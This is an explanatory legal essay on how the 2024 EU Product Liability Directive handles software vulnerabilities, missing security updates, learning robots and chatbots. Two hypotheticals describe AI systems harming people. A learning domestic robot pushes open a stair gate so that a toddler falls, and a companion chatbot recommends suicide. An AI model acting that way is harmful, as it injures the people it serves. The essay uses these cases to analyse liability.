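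## Who pays for unpatched vulnerabilities and for AI that changes by learning?

A product can also become dangerous when the manufacturer sends no update. Somebody may find a weakness in software that has run safely for years, or an AI system may learn a harmful behaviour in its owner's home.

### When a vulnerability is a defect

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The Commission's 2022 proposal allowed a court to find a product defective because of a vulnerability, without further condition. The European Parliament's Amendment 25, a committee text, limited this to products that fail safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements in EU or national law. Under Amendment 76, also a committee text, the requirements a court should consider when it assesses a defect had to come from legislation and aim to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

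Suppose every smart oven of one model has the same factory password. A stranger uses it to switch on an oven at night, and the kitchen burns down. If a law bans shared passwords to prevent accidents, the homeowner has a strong case under either amendment. If the only relevant law protects privacy, Amendment 76 would have made that law harder to rely on. If there is no relevant law, Amendment 25 suggests that the shared password is not a defect.

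The homeowner could still have argued that the product lacked the safety that people may expect, because Amendment 70 kept this as a separate ground for finding a defect. Amendment 25 changed only a recital, so it probably could not have removed that ground.

The lawmakers dropped both limits from the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024). Recital 32 gives a breach of cybersecurity requirements as just one example of how a vulnerability can make a product defective. Article 10(2)(b) still links the rule to the damage, in a way that helps the claimant. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered.

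Many of these rules are in the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of connected products. The draft that Izquierdo Grau describes required manufacturers to deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, the Commission official Omar Ennaji said in January 2023 that a court could find a product defective even if it met EU safety standards.

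Victims of some attacks get nothing under the directive even if the product is defective. If an attacker wipes a family's photos, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, unless it has a free backup. If the attacker copies the photos and publishes them, the family has to rely on other law, such as data protection law, because the directive does not cover leaks.

### When a security update is missing

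Many vulnerabilities are mistakes in the original code that nobody noticed. The later-defect exemption does not cover these, but a manufacturer could try to rely on it when the threat changes. For example, a smart lock might use encryption that was secure in 2027 but that researchers learn to break in 2031. The manufacturer could then argue that the lock was safe when it was new.

The Commission proposed removing the exemption if the defect was due to a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety and this was within the manufacturer's control. Parliament's committees kept this rule, but in Amendment 104 they limited it to the product's reasonably expected lifespan. In Amendment 100 they used a different test, covering only updates that the law required.

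Suppose the law requires five years of updates for the lock, and a court decides that the lock's expected lifespan is eight years. The manufacturer can still send updates but doesn't. The table shows whether the manufacturer could use the later-defect exemption under each rule, assuming the missing update was necessary for safety and within its control.

| When the harm occurs | Amendment 100 alone | Amendment 104 alone | 2024 Directive |
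|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | No | No | No |
| Year 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Year 9 | Yes | Yes | No |

The committees adopted both amendments, so a court would have had to combine them. The manufacturer would probably have lost the exemption in year 7, because Amendment 104 belonged to a paragraph that overrode it. But if the manufacturer had decided to stop providing updates after year 5, it could have used Amendment 16 to argue that the missing update was no longer within its control. That would have made Amendment 104 much less effective.

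The lawmakers resolved the conflict by dropping both limits. Article 11(2)(c) requires only that the missing update was necessary to maintain safety and within the manufacturer's control. The lock's manufacturer could still win in year 9, but it would have to persuade the court that nobody is entitled to expect a lock of that age to resist new attacks.

In recital 51, the European Parliament and Council of the EU add that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, which is compatible with Article 11(2)(c). An owner cannot sue merely because the manufacturer has ended support, but if the product is defective and somebody gets hurt, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the danger arose later. The final wording of the recital is more careful than the Commission's, which made manufacturers liable for failing to supply security updates. It only denies them an exemption,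 so the usual burden of proof stays with the claimant.

Ennaji gave the example of a phone that overcharges and burns its user. He said one could consider the software defective if an update might have prevented the damage. Suppose the phone is safe when new, but by 2030 its battery has aged and the original charging settings make it overheat. The manufacturer has software that would fix this but sends it only to newer models. The manufacturer cannot use the later-defect exemption, because it could have sent the update to the older phone too. The user can claim for the burn and for a scorched sofa, but not for the phone itself.

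This example involves no hacker, and the recitals on missing updates are mostly about cybersecurity. The committees strengthened that emphasis in Amendment 40 by changing "software updates" to "security updates". But the phone's user should still be able to rely on Article 11(2)(c), which covers any update necessary to maintain safety, because the recital cannot narrow the article.

Ennaji also spoke of a failure to provide a "known" cybersecurity update, but the article does not require the manufacturer to have known about the problem. If nobody could have known about it, the manufacturer would need the development-risk defence.

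Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal, thinks this defence should hardly ever work for vulnerabilities, because manufacturers can consult a European database of them and update their products, and it is hard to think of a vulnerability that nobody could have detected or foreseen. This is convincing for familiar mistakes, but a database contains only what somebody has already found, and a new method of attack might defeat every existing test. Izquierdo Grau also relies on the recital about missing updates, but that recital restricts only the later-defect exemption. The defence therefore seems to remain available for a truly new attack. If the manufacturer can still send updates, however, it probably remains available only until somebody publishes a way of detecting the weakness.

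### Hackers and owners who do not update

The oven's manufacturer might argue that the hacker who started the fire should pay. The hacker may well be liable too, but under Article 13(1) this does not reduce what the homeowner can claim from the manufacturer. If the hacker can be found, the manufacturer can try to recover the money from them under national law.

In Amendment 106, the committees proposed a broader rule covering any "event outside the control of the economic operator", with third parties as one example. It might also have covered a power surge that combined with a defect to cause a fire. The final article returns to acts and omissions of third parties.

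This rule applies only if the product is defective, so a company's best argument is often that its security was good enough. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that the public is not entitled to absolute safety. A court could decide that an oven should resist a stranger with a factory password but need not resist a foreign intelligence service.

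An owner who ignores an update may receive less compensation or none, because Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse it if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. In Amendment 107, the committees expressly included cases in which the injured person does not install an available update that would have mitigated the defect. Amendment 43 made a similar change to the recital. The final article does not mention updates, but recital 55 refers to a person who "negligently failed" to install them. Someone who never saw the notification, or whose device had run out of storage for the update, may not have been negligent.

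Under a harsher rule in Recital 51, the manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if its installation was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner did not install it. In Amendment 40, the European Parliament proposed softening this rule by considering whether the owner could reasonably be expected to install the update, given their technical abilities. The lawmakers left that protection out.

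The result may depend on when the defect arose:

- If the flaw was in the original code, the later-defect exemption is unavailable. The court can reduce the owner's compensation only for fault.
- If the danger arose later and the owner did not install the update, the manufacturer may keep the exemption and pay nothing, even if the owner was not negligent.

It would be odd for an elderly owner who did not understand the update screen to receive full compensation in the first case and none in the second. A court could avoid this by deciding that a manufacturer has not supplied an update if ordinary users cannot install it. But the recital does not state this explicitly, whereas Amendment 40 did.

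A guest's claim raises the same difficulty. The owner's carelessness is not the guest's fault, so Article 13(2) gives no reason to reduce the guest's compensation. But if the danger arose after the sale and the owner ignored the update, the manufacturer could try to use the later-defect exemption against the guest.

### A robot that learns a dangerous behaviour

Under the Commission's proposal, a court assessing a defect would have considered the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn after deployment". The committees' Amendment 74 referred instead to an ability to acquire new features or knowledge after the product was on the market or in service. Article 7(2)(c) of the final text covers both products that continue to learn and those that acquire new features.

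In recital 32, the lawmakers write that people can legitimately expect software and algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. They add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harmful behaviour. The second statement came from the member states' governments. In the working paper of 8 December 2023, the Council of the EU's version of the recital contains almost the same sentence, but Parliament's has no equivalent.

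Suppose a domestic robot goes on the market in April 2027. It learns from experience how to tidy a house faster, and the manufacturer never sends it an update. By 2029 it has learned to push light obstacles out of its way. It pushes open a stair gate, and a toddler falls down the stairs.

The family's best argument is that the robot was defective from the start, because its design allowed it to learn to push things without recognising safety barriers. The European Law Institute supports this approach. If a product becomes dangerous because its manufacturer designed it to learn, the ability to learn dangerous behaviour can itself be the defect. The robot already had that ability in April 2027, so the later-defect exemption fails.

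The manufacturer could reply that an accident does not prove a defect, and that every useful learning system sometimes makes mistakes. Read literally, recital 32 would make the manufacturer liable for any harm from unexpected behaviour, but Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect. The family doesn't necessarily have to find the faulty code, because a court can look at how the robot behaves. The presumption of a defect in technically difficult cases may also help them.

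A court might instead decide that the defect was the particular habit the robot had learned by 2029. The later-defect exemption would then apply unless the software exception removed it. Recital 50 includes machine-learning algorithms among the software for which a manufacturer remains liable if it has control, and supplying the software is enough for control. This suggests that the manufacturer would be liable even though nobody sent an update.

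If the robot never connects to the internet, the manufacturer has a better counterargument. It supplied the learning algorithm, but the household's data shaped the habit, and the manufacturer could not correct it. The European Law Institute considers that harmful learning will "typically" result from the design and so occur under the manufacturer's control. That allows for exceptions, such as when an owner deliberately trains the robot to open the gate.

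The development-risk defence depends on the same choice between the design and the habit.

| What the court treats as the defect | Later-defect exemption | Development-risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| A design that allowed unsafe learning | Fails, because the defect existed at the start | Very unlikely to succeed, because the general risk was well known |
| The habit of pushing open stair gates | Probably fails, because of the exception for software | Could succeed if no existing method would have revealed it |

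Izquierdo Grau would reject the defence in both rows. An AI system bases its decisions on the data available to it, so its behaviour is predictable within limits, and any remaining unpredictability is an inherent risk of the product, not an unknown one. Izquierdo Grau gives the example of autonomous cars that learn from others in their fleet, which makes their decisions easier to predict.

Izquierdo Grau also quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who took an opposing view in 2020. They expected the defence to play "a key role" for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms, although its requirements were very high. Their view has some force, because a manufacturer may know that a robot could do something unexpected without being able to discover that it will open a stair gate. More data from a fleet may make ordinary decisions predictable without revealing a rare one.

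Even so, the robot's manufacturer would probably lose. It would have to prove that no available simulation or household trial could have revealed the habit, and stair gates are an obvious thing to test. If the robot is connected and others in the fleet start opening gates in 2028, the defect becomes discoverable while the manufacturer can still send an update. An offline robot avoids that problem, but a learning machine that nobody can correct may be unsafe by design.

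Under recital 40, continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification, which restarts the ten-year period for claims. Whether it does can depend on what the manufacturer foresaw in its initial risk assessment, so a manufacturer might write there that its robot "may learn new tasks" and argue that it foresaw every later change. A court should probably require a more specific description, since otherwise the most adaptable systems would almost never count as substantially modified.

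### Do the rules cover chatbots?

People in the United States have sued the providers of social media and chatbots over addiction, depression and suicide. In an analysis published in June 2026, the European Law Institute, an independent research body based in Vienna, said it expects similar cases in Europe.

The main difficulty is that the directive covers software supplied as a service but does not cover services as such. The institute suggests asking who primarily uses the software. It proposes four criteria:

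- who chooses this software over other ways of doing the task
- who decides when and how often to run it
- who enters the prompts or other input
- who first checks the output.

When a lonely person talks to a companion chatbot, the answer to all four questions is normally that person, so the institute considers the chatbot a product. If the chatbot strongly recommends suicide and the person is severely injured in an attempt, the provider could be liable as its manufacturer. When a hospital uses AI to examine a tissue sample, the hospital is the user, and the hospital's interpretation of the result is a service. The AI system is still a product, and its developer may be liable for it.

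On the opposing reading, a hosted chatbot is a service. The institute justifies product liability on the ground that supplying a product and using it are separate, so the manufacturer can remove defects beforehand. That separation is weaker for a chatbot, because the provider runs it on its own servers and can change it between messages. But cloud software counts as a product, so hosting alone cannot make a chatbot a service. The institute's reading seems better for an ordinary consumer chatbot, though the institute calls its test tentative and leaves the decision to the EU's Court of Justice.

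A provider might also argue that a chatbot produces only information, which is not a product. In its *Krone* judgment of 2021, the Court refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The institute distinguishes between displaying information and generating it. If somebody posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistakenly writes eight hours instead of eight minutes, a platform that only displays the post should not be liable for the resulting skin injury, but it could be if its own AI generated the wrong time. But recital 13 excludes information without an exception for text that software generates. The best answer is that the claim concerns the software's faulty operation, and the recital expressly treats AI systems as software.

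If a court decided that the chatbot was a service, the claimant could make two other arguments. The first relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case in which the Court applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital operator had made for its own medical services. A provider that develops software for its own service might be liable in the same way. The second is that the app that gives access to the chatbot is the product, and the chatbot is a related service that forms part of it. The institute doubts whether either argument would work when the software and the service are closely interwoven.

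Winning on this point would not guarantee compensation. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but not ordinary distress, purely financial loss or discrimination alone. National courts would have to decide what safety the public can expect of a chatbot and apply national rules on causation, which differ when the harm results directly from the user's own decision. Claimants can still sue for negligence, but in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal to harmonise the rules of evidence for such AI cases.

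The new directive does not cover products that were on the market before its start date, so a provider may argue that it does not cover a chatbot released in 2023. A claimant could reply that a later model changed the chatbot so much that it became a new product. Whether the directive applies would then depend on the test for substantial modification, which is hard to use for a system that changes every few weeks.
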